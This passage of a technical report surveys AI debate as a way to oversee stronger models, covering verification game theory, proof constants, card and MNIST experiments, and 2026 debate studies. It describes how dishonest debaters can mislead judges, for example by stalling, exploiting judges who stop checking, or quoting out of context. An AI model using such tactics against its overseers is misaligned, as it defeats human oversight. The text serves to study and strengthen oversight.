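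The employer's problem has only one L, so its weight is the smallest of the three probabilities, which is 10 percent in every row of the table. In the first row, workers who did well only in the first job always lie, while those who did well only in the second lie a third of the time. Of 100 applicants, 70 claim to have done well in both jobs, including 50 who are honest and 10 liars of each kind. Phoning either boss leads to 10 mistakes. Accepting all 70 without a call leads to 20 mistakes, and rejecting them all leads to 50. The employer therefore has no reason to depart from the rule of phoning the first boss.

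This depends on some workers telling lies that gain them nothing. Under the rule, the workers who did well only in the second job never get hired, so they don't mind whether they lie. If they all told the truth, the employer could phone the second boss and make no mistakes, so the employer would no longer want to follow the rule.

In the third row, half of the workers who did well only in the first job lie, as do a third of those who did well only in the second. The employer hears 30 claims, ten from honest workers and ten from each kind of liar. Rejecting everyone, phoning the first boss and phoning the second boss each lead to ten mistakes, so the employer is willing to reject everyone.

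The general proof has the same two cases. If the rule sometimes rejects an honest claim, the honest speakers and the two kinds of liar are equally common among those who make that claim, so rejecting is as good as checking either fact. If the rule never rejects an honest claim, the two kinds of liar are equally common and neither outnumbers the honest speakers, so checking either fact is optimal. The liars can't do better either, because the dual gives weight only to Ls whose three chances of a mistake add up to exactly 1.

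Glazer and Rubinstein call the result surprising but don't think a rule has to be credible to be plausible. A judge might keep to a rule to protect their reputation, for example. They also consider credibility a fairly weak test, because it lets the judge believe anything after a message that no speaker was expected to send.

### When nobody lies

In the economic models, the judge has a reason to check because the persuader may lie. A successful debate leaves no lies to catch, so the judge has no reason to check if checking takes any effort. The argument below is this report's own.

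In the earlier hearing, Bob has read all 1,000 receipts and must name one whether or not he sees an error. Suppose Alice pays a fine if the judge catches her in a lie. If the judge always checks the receipt Bob names, lying can only cost her money, so she makes only true claims. But because the judge then finds a matching receipt every time, a judge who is free to choose will stop opening the drawer if it takes even a little effort. Once Alice expects this, she will start lying again.

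For example, suppose a check costs the judge $10 and accepting a false claim costs $1,000. Alice gains G if the judge accepts her claim and pays a fine of 9G if a check shows it is false. Lying then loses her money on average once the judge checks more than one claim in ten. A judge who is committed to checking slightly more than that hears only true claims and spends about $1 per claim.

A judge who is free to skip the check can't achieve this. A $10 check is worthwhile only if at least 1 percent of claims are false. In equilibrium, exactly 1 percent are false and the judge checks one claim in ten. The average cost to the judge is then $10 per claim, ten times what it would be if the judge were bound.

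The employer in the first row of the table doesn't have this problem. Those applicants lose nothing by lying, so some keep doing it, and phoning the first boss prevents ten bad hires for every 70 claims. The call is worth making if it costs less than a seventh as much as a bad hire.

In AI debate, the training reward can commit the judge to checking. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a "judge system", built around a language model, that reads each transcript and gives the two debaters zero-sum rewards. Such a system applies its rule without considering whether each check is worthwhile. But developers still decide how often people verify its verdicts. If the debaters have seemed honest for months, those human checks will look like a waste of money, even if they are keeping the debaters honest.

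### When the same question gets different answers

A single check can settle a dispute about addition because the sum has only one right answer. When the disputed step is a human judgement, two people may answer differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as picking a person at random and asking for their judgement, so each question has a probability of getting a "yes". Their protocol for this case covers procedures that say "yes" at least two thirds of the time when Alice's claim is true and at most a third of the time when it is false. For each step of the procedure:

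1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The entry is "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or objects, which ends the debate.

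If Bob objects, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the difference is too large and wins otherwise. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

The second step prevents either debater from choosing the entries. If one of them picks uniformly at random from the whole range, the combined number is also uniformly random, whatever the other picks. Questioning separate copies of the debaters keeps each number hidden until both are fixed.

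In the caffeine review that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, Alice might leave out a study and say there is a 3/4 chance that a person would see a flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge shows the study to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

### The Lipschitz condition

Alice's probabilities can be slightly wrong without Bob or the judge noticing. Over a long procedure, these small errors could add up and change the result, so the theorem requires a *Lipschitz condition*. Let O be the true pattern of human answers and O′ any other pattern, and let ε be the largest difference between them in the probability of a "yes" to any one question. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz if replacing O with O′ changes its probability of saying "yes" by at most K times ε:

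|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| ≤ Kε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition by comparing an average with a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose a procedure picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports that person's answer. If each person's chance of saying "yes" changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that the procedure reports "yes" also changes by at most one point, so K is 1. Now suppose all 1,000 people have settled views, and the procedure reports whether an odd number of them say "yes". K is then 1,000, and if each person has a 1 percent chance of answering wrongly, the result is practically a coin toss.

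A majority vote falls between these extremes, and its K depends on how close the vote is. By this report's calculation, K is about 2.3 for a vote of 1,001 people who each say "yes" with 90 percent probability. It rises to about 25 if opinion is so evenly divided that "yes" wins only two thirds of the time.

If the condition holds, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The number of people the judge must ask grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the procedure.

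### How many people the judge must ask

The 2023 paper prints exact constants. It sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

r = 192 · d² · log 100

answers. Alice loses if her probability differs from the observed share by at least 1/(4d). When K = 1, d is 150 and 192 × 150² is 4,320,000. The logarithm must be the natural one, because the proof needs 2e^(−r/(192d²)) to equal 1/50. Since log 100 is then about 4.605, the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to one question. With that many, the judge can tell whether Alice is wrong by a sixth of a percentage point.

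| Procedure | K | Answers needed if Bob objects |
|---|---|---|
| report the answer of one random person | 1 | 20 million |
| majority of 1,001 people, each 90% likely to say "yes" | about 2.3 | about 100 million |
| majority of 1,001 people, where "yes" wins two thirds of the time | about 25 | about 12 billion |
| whether an odd number of 1,000 people say "yes" | 1,000 | 20 trillion |

In all four cases, the judge could carry out the procedure by asking at most 1,001 people. With these constants, the protocol saves human effort only on procedures that need more than 20 million human answers, even when K is 1. For the contract with 1,000 passages, reading the whole document would take far less work than settling one objection. By comparison, the 23 bits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count for a circuit of a million gates are enough only because each bit has one definite value.

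Much of this total comes from a loose proof. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that is sharper in this case, reduces 19.9 million to 3.3 million with no other change. Setting d to 15 instead of 150 reduces it further to about 33,000, and the honest side would still win at least 54 percent of the time. Both reductions are this report's own calculations. The judge could also avoid sampling by defining the right answer as the view of a fixed panel. If 500 lawyers have settled opinions, asking each one once gives the exact share who hold each view.

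The printed constants aren't definitive either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, using different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which documents the code, that version counts only oracle queries as time and requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate. When a mathematician asked about the 3/5, Irving replied that it only has to be above one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can then make the chance of error as low as the judge likes. Raising the chance of a correct verdict from 60 to 99 percent takes about 130 debates.

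*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) presents Lean code for a protocol that calls on the judge only if Bob rejects one of Alice's probabilities. Honest debates therefore need no human answers. But this makes it even more important that the judge commit to checking Bob's objections. If an honest Bob objects only to real errors, a judge facing 20 million questions will be tempted to accept his objections without checking them. Once Bob expects that, he can win every debate by objecting.

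The debaters have to do a lot of work even if nobody objects. In the proof, an honest debater in a procedure with 1,000 steps draws about 50 million simulated answers per step to estimate each probability. The answers are the model's own predictions, so drawing them takes computing time but no human effort.

### Errors that more answers cannot fix

Taking more samples reduces random error. If each rater has an independent 10 percent chance of misreading a passage, the majority of 1,001 raters will almost certainly be right. But if a cleverly worded passage fools 90 percent of them, asking 20 million people will only estimate that percentage more precisely. The theorem treats the pattern of human answers as the truth, so an honest Alice must report that 90 percent of people would approve the passage.

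The Lipschitz condition doesn't help with such errors because it limits the effect of small changes to any number of answers, while a systematic error can completely change the answer to a single question. ε is then close to 1, and for any K of 1 or more the condition barely limits how much the output can change. Fractional block sensitivity measures robustness to a few wrong sub-claims, and a procedure can have that robustness without meeting the Lipschitz condition, or the reverse.

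Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. They suggest studying errors that are limited in number but can fall on any question, and errors that fall on a random selection of questions.

Shared errors can also undermine attempts to make an argument more robust. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines this problem in prover-estimator debate. One way to make an argument stable in this protocol is to support each sub-claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but this assumes the pieces are independent. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset count as ten votes but can all be wrong together. The protocol's designers had already acknowledged that asking the oracle questions cannot verify independence.

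### What a speaker can add to an unreliable check

Economists have also studied judges whose checks are unreliable. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, considers a firm deciding whether to promote a worker. The worker knows his own ability, but the firm sees only a noisy signal of it, such as a sales record. The worker makes a statement before he knows what the signal will show.

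Silva proves that, for any prior, the statement is worthless to the firm if the signals are *ordered*. Signals are ordered if the firm can rank them so that each step up favors every worker it wants to promote over every worker it doesn't. Sales records are ordered if better workers tend to sell more. Every worker, good or bad, then wants the firm to judge him by the same standard.

The worker's statement can help if good workers stand out in different ways. Suppose the job needs both technical and social skills, and the firm has a noisy signal of each. The firm can let workers choose between an overall assessment and a test of one skill with a high pass mark. Silva shows how to set the marks so that specialists gain from choosing the test of their best skill, while workers the firm doesn't want still do best with the overall assessment. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge similarly lets the speaker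 name one of two numbers and requires it to be at least 2/3.

Statements can also help when a test makes errors in no particular direction. Suppose a product has one of ten grades, five good and five bad. One product in five is good, and the grades within each group are equally likely. A test reports the true grade 55 percent of the time and each of the other nine 5 percent of the time. If all wrong decisions are equally serious, a buyer who ignores the seller's statements does best to reject every product, even those that test as good, and is wrong 20 percent of the time.

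Now suppose the buyer asks the seller for the grade and buys only if the seller claims a good grade and the test matches it. Sellers of good products tell the truth, because this raises their chance of a match from 5 percent to 55 percent. Sellers of bad products have a 5 percent chance whichever good grade they claim. The buyer misses 45 percent of the good products and buys 5 percent of the bad ones, for a total error rate of 13 percent.

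As with the employer, the best rule depends on the prior. If 60 percent of products are good, requiring a match leads to errors 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for buying whenever the test shows a good grade.

The buyer doesn't have to commit to the rule. If sellers of bad products choose evenly among the five good grades, the product is more likely to be good than bad after a match, and more likely to be bad after a mismatch. Silva uses a 2019 theorem by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman to explain that the buyer doesn't need to commit more generally in the model.

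A speaker may also know which check is reliable. In another of Silva's examples, only one of several referees can judge a paper, and the author knows which one. The other referees' opinions are unrelated to the paper's quality. If even the author of the worst possible paper would have a better chance with the capable referee, the editor does best to let the author name a referee and to follow that referee's opinion.

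In all these examples, the judge knows how often the signal is wrong for each type of speaker. This lets Silva's model handle systematic errors that would make a poll of human raters unreliable, but only if the judge already knows about those errors.

### Accepting only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires less knowledge. A person reviewing an AI model's claim needs only two bounds for each check: q, the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly, and c, the lowest chance that the person does so. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes to

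q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. A false claim has at most a δ chance of ever reaching that score, however the model adapts its answers. The model's explanations don't change the score, however eloquent they are.

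Several easy checks can be safer than one thorough check. In the paper's example, a person reviews the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying them again would expose any error, but the person does this correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2 percent. The person could instead use a quick randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests take the same total effort and lower the maximum chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent. They also slightly lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product, from 93.8 to 91.1 percent. The figures for human reliability are assumed rather than measured.

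More checks also give an honest claim more chances to fail. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks them at random, making a mistake 1 percent of the time. If the schedule fails only one requirement, each check has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. By this report's calculation, the reviewer needs 302 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good one is then only about 5 percent. If an opponent always names the failed requirement, one check is enough, and the reviewer is right at least 99 percent of the time on both good and bad schedules. But, as with the faded receipts, the 1 percent error rate must then hold even for the requirements hardest to check.

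The reviewer can calculate the evidence score without a prior, because the score isn't the probability that a claim is true, but needs a prior to decide how far to trust an accepted claim. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 matrix products are correct. With the five quick tests, the reviewer accepts about 91 correct products and up to 29 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of those accepted could be wrong. The same applies to any debate protocol that sometimes makes mistakes.

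## What experiments show about cited facts and disputed steps

The one-fact model makes exact predictions about how often a judge will be wrong, and these can be tested with numbered cards. For *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham, half as speakers and half as judges. A computer dealt each speaker two cards with values from 1 to 9. The speaker told the judge both values, truthfully or not, and the judge accepted or rejected the hand. In one version, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, and in another the threshold was 9. Speakers earned a point whenever the judge accepted, and judges earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners, and each point paid 50 pence.

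Some judges saw no card, some chose a card to look at after hearing the claim, and others saw a card that the speaker chose. The game closely resembles the problem with two numbers between 0 and 1, where the best rule was to require a fact of at least 2/3. With a threshold of 11, the best rule is to accept anyone who can show a 7 or higher. This rule is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands, because it accepts 12 bad ones, such as 7 and 1, and rejects three good ones (5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6). In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) found 15 Ls that share no hands, which proves that no rule makes fewer mistakes.

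| Judge's mistakes | Threshold of 11 | Threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| judge sees no card | 48% | 36% |
| judge chooses the card | 22% | 13% |
| speaker chooses the card | 23% | 17% |
| best possible rule with one card | 19% | 11% |

In theory, who chooses the card makes no difference in this problem, and Burdea and colleagues found no significant difference. However, only the judges who left the choice to the speaker did significantly worse than the theoretical optimum.

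With the threshold at 11, judges made a similar number of mistakes whether they or the speaker chose the card to check, but the mistakes were different. Speakers almost always showed their higher card, while judges checked the higher of two claims only 65 percent of the time, more like auditors trying to catch a liar. Judges accepted 68 percent of the bad hands that contained a 7 or higher when the speaker chose, compared with 44 percent when the judge chose. But judges who chose for themselves accepted more of the bad hands in which both cards were low. In their first draft, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) had expected judges to do better when the speaker chose, because showing your best card is an obvious strategy. Speakers did use that strategy, but judges didn't make fewer mistakes as a result.

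The judges would have done better with Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, which is to check the higher claim and accept only if it is true, at least 7, and part of a claimed total of at least 11. According to the 2020 version's calculations from the recorded claims, it would have been wrong 15 percent of the time. This is below the theoretical 19 percent partly because about one in five speakers with a bad hand admitted it, although there was no penalty for lying. On the same recorded claims, checking a card at random and accepting if it matched the claim would have been wrong 21 percent of the time. That rule's error rate would be 27 percent, counting through the 81 hands, if speakers lied as well as they could.

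These judges didn't have to follow a rule, so the experiment also bears on whether a judge needs to commit to one. The best rule is credible only if liars spread their lies over different claims. If everyone holding a 7 and a card below 4 claimed to have 7 and 4, three quarters of the claims in which the judge found the 7 would still be false. Students did bunch their lies in this way. They had a good hand in only 38 of the 129 cases where they claimed 7 and 4. Even so, a judge who checked the 7 and accepted if it was real would have been right 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for rejecting every such claim, because many of the liars didn't have the 7 either.

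### Six pixels of a digit

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested a debate between two programs that held facts the judge lacked. Both programs saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, but the judge, a small neural network, could not see it. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misstate them.

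The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters had no training. Before each move they searched through 10,000 possible continuations, with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates debate between nearly perfect players.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change the false digit | Debate, liar names the false digit first |
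|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate therefore raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Letting debaters choose the pixels produced only part of the gain. In the third column, the judge still picks from all ten digits, as it does with random pixels, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. In the last column, the liar must name one false digit before the first move, and the judge compares only the two digits named. Making the liar name a digit in advance accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement with four pixels. Fixing Alice's list of receipts in advance helped for the same reason.

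The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. If dark pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing one where an 8 would have a stroke. The debaters in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 model were similarly limited to showing facts in their own favor.

None of this tests the theorem that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, because the MNIST judge lacked data, not computing power. A whole image has 784 pixels, and an ordinary classifier that sees all of them rarely misreads the digit. The debaters were playing a disclosure game, in which each side chooses which true facts to show. They derived no claim from an earlier one and had no long computation to narrow down to a single step. The judge was unusually naive even for a disclosure game, because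 it treated the pixels as a random sample instead of allowing for the debaters' choices, as Glazer and Rubinstein's judge does.

The cat-or-dog game in the same paper comes closer to a one-check debate with an informed opponent, because the debaters can also describe the photograph in words. If Alice misstates a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left a formal experiment for later.

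### When revealed facts favor the truth

The model by Kovařík and Carey, called *feature debate*, generalises the MNIST game. The features w = (w₁, w₂, …) are numbers from 0 to 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. The debaters, who know every feature, announce answers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge calculates f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world is. The first debater scores

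|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second loses the same amount. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, on the grounds that a debater gains nothing from a lie that the opponent can point out and the judge can test and punish.

A debater scores well by predicting the judge's final answer, which may be far from the truth. If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the judge always learns the right answer. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's answer can be completely wrong in the worst case, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

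Suppose the question is whether ten yes-or-no features are all "yes". Each feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and each debater can reveal five. If all ten are "yes", the honest debater reveals five of them, while the opponent reveals five features unrelated to the question. The judge then puts the probability that all ten are "yes" at 1/32. In the one-check debate, by contrast, Alice could defend 1,000 receipts at once because she was allowed to state amounts that nobody had shown yet. Kovařík and Carey suggest adding such claims to their model and consider them critical to the success of debate.

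Questions about whether an odd number of features are "yes" also cause trouble. Each unseen feature is equally likely to reverse the answer, so the judge stays at 50 percent unless one debater can reveal every relevant feature. A dishonest debater can also stall when an unlikely problem would make the answer zero and an equally unlikely fact would cancel that problem. If both are true, the dishonest debater reveals the problem, and the honest one has to spend a turn revealing the fact that cancels it.

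The model also suggests that if changing the speaking order greatly changes the judge's final estimate, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. Let L and H be the final estimates under the two orders, assuming best play. Every answer between L and H is then optimal for a debater, so the possible error is at least (H − L)/2.

In MNIST games where the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won 67.4 percent of six-pixel games when it moved first and 81.5 percent when it moved second. With four pixels, it won 51.0 and 68.4 percent. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the results were more accurate, and the gap between moving first and moving second shrank to about 3 points with either number of pixels.

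Feature debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, each debater shows the strongest facts on their own side, and the order of play doesn't matter. Any error comes from facts that nobody had time to show. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Four facts favor the claim by factors of 8, 4, 2 and 2, and four others count against it by a factor of 4 each. With all eight facts, the odds are 128 to 256, so the claim has a 1 in 3 chance of being true. If each debater can show only two, the odds are 32 to 16, and the judge gives the claim a 2 in 3 chance.

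The error is small if the omitted facts have little effect on the answer. In another version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the weight of the features halves from one to the next, so the i-th can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ. After N arguments from each side, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. For N = 100, that is L/1,024. Disclosure therefore favors the truth when a few facts determine most of the answer, and it works badly for claims that need every fact to be good.

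### Quotations from a hidden text

Early experiments on debate in natural language used quotations in place of pixels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, reviews this work, most of which used QuALITY, a set of long passages with reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the passage. The judge could see only the short quotations they chose and confirmation that these came from the text.

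A verified quotation is a held fact that a debater can't forge but can take out of context. The judge won't see the surrounding sentences unless the other debater quotes them, so an informed opponent should help, but the results were mixed. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues reported gains with AI debaters in 2024, and training debaters through self-play the same year raised judges' accuracy by about 4 percent.

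Debate had a smaller advantage when the judge could also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. They found smaller gains over *consultancy*, in which a single AI model argues for an answer without an opponent, and in some cases debate did worse than the judge answering alone.

Some of debate's apparent advantage may also have come from a weak comparison. Elasky and colleagues point out that several experiments forced the consultant to defend an assigned answer even if it would never have chosen that answer. A judge who hears only the consultant, which argues for a wrong answer half the time, will do badly.

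### Judges who can see the whole problem

The 2026 studies come closer to the situation that AI debate was meant for, in which the judge has the data but finds the question too hard. Carro and colleagues ran 200 debates between one model defending a true statement and another defending a false one. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. This result suggests caution about experiments that use a weak AI model as a stand-in for a person, as both of the following studies do.

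In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and all the arguments. The researchers averaged each judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who always said "correct" would score badly.

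The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
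| logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped substantially in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. In the first three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same improvement, so the gain did not come simply from using more computation.

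Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the last two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five cases. The explanation fits the theory of debate, since a Bob who can't find the error adds little, and a judge who accepts his objection without checking it skips the step that the theory's guarantees depend on.

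A good objection in this experiment was easy to check. The critic might name an input that makes a program fail, or a puzzle grid where the proposed pattern gives the wrong picture. This resembles naming a faulty step, but a failing input shows that the program is wrong without identifying the faulty line. The judge could also examine everything else, and had to decide whether the whole solution was correct.

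Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether or not they saw a second round. Every round matters in bisection because each one replaces the question with a smaller one. These debaters only made another speech about the same solution, so the result isn't evidence against bisection.

### When the debaters settle it themselves

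Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a method in which two models try to settle their disagreement. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the other method, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and either could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

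| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 19.6% |
| debate | 49.2% |
| two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and question sets. Debate did about as well as a coin toss between the two proposed answers. But a judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, more often than with any of the four methods.

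The judge almost never had to rule on a crux, which resembles a disputed step. In the runs for which Jiang and colleagues report the judge's behavior, the two models agreed in 607 cases and remained divided in 12. When they agreed, the judge adopted their answer in all but two cases. The result therefore mostly measures how well two models can settle a question between themselves. They sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and then neither model argued against it to the judge.

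Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to find the truth, while debate theorists want guarantees that hold even when a debater isn't. They prove that a weak enough judge does at least as well with their method, disagreement resolution, as with debate, provided the models' confidence is reasonably accurate. In the proof, a judge with no ability of its own chooses between the debaters at random. Cross-examination instead relies on a weak judge who may have no idea which answer is right but can reliably check a single step. With stronger judges, the advantage of disagreement resolution disappeared. In a separate comparison using one pair of models, debate was about 3 to 4 points ahead for the two stronger judges.

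### Predictions that remain untested

Neither of these 2026 experiments makes the verdict depend on one disputed step. Nor does *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where the judge is told to decide whether Alice's original final answer is correct. Under cross-examination, by contrast, one bad line would be enough to make Alice lose, even if her answer was right. OpenAI's earlier human debates came closer, with one disputed claim per round, but have no published failure rates.

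So none of these experiments tests the central prediction of the step-checking theorems, which is that if Bob can find the faulty step, the judge's accuracy should not fall as the argument gets longer. Researchers could test this by planting one error in calculations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines and showing the judge only the line that Bob names. They could then make the error harder for Bob to find and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy falls. This would also show whether people can judge an isolated step as reliably as the proofs assume.

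These experiments also don't directly test the theories about obfuscated arguments. None measured whether training teaches Alice to divide a question so that Bob can't find her error, or whether a trained Bob can give probabilities good enough for prover-estimator debate. Nor did any vary how easily a few wrong sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between allowing fragile arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them. If they are right, random checks should verify a majority of 60 papers with far less computation than a chain of 99 claims that must all be true.

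The Nottingham experiment also leaves parts of the economic theory untested. It used only two facts, so it could not show whether the chance of catching a single false fact falls to 1 in 1,000 when there are 1,000 facts. It also used a problem in which judges gain nothing from unpredictable checks. A better test of random checking would be the problem of two readings that are supposed to differ, where unpredictable checks nearly halve the mistakes.

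The effect of an informed opponent would be the easiest to test. A third student could look at both cards, choose which one the judge sees, and earn a point whenever the judge rejects the hand. Under the rule for the one-check debate, mistakes should fall from 15 in 81 hands to zero. Real students would probably still make some mistakes, because the speakers in Nottingham misreported about 8 percent of their good hands even when the judge chose which card to check. If they were equally careless with an opponent watching, the judge would wrongly reject about 4 percent of all hands.
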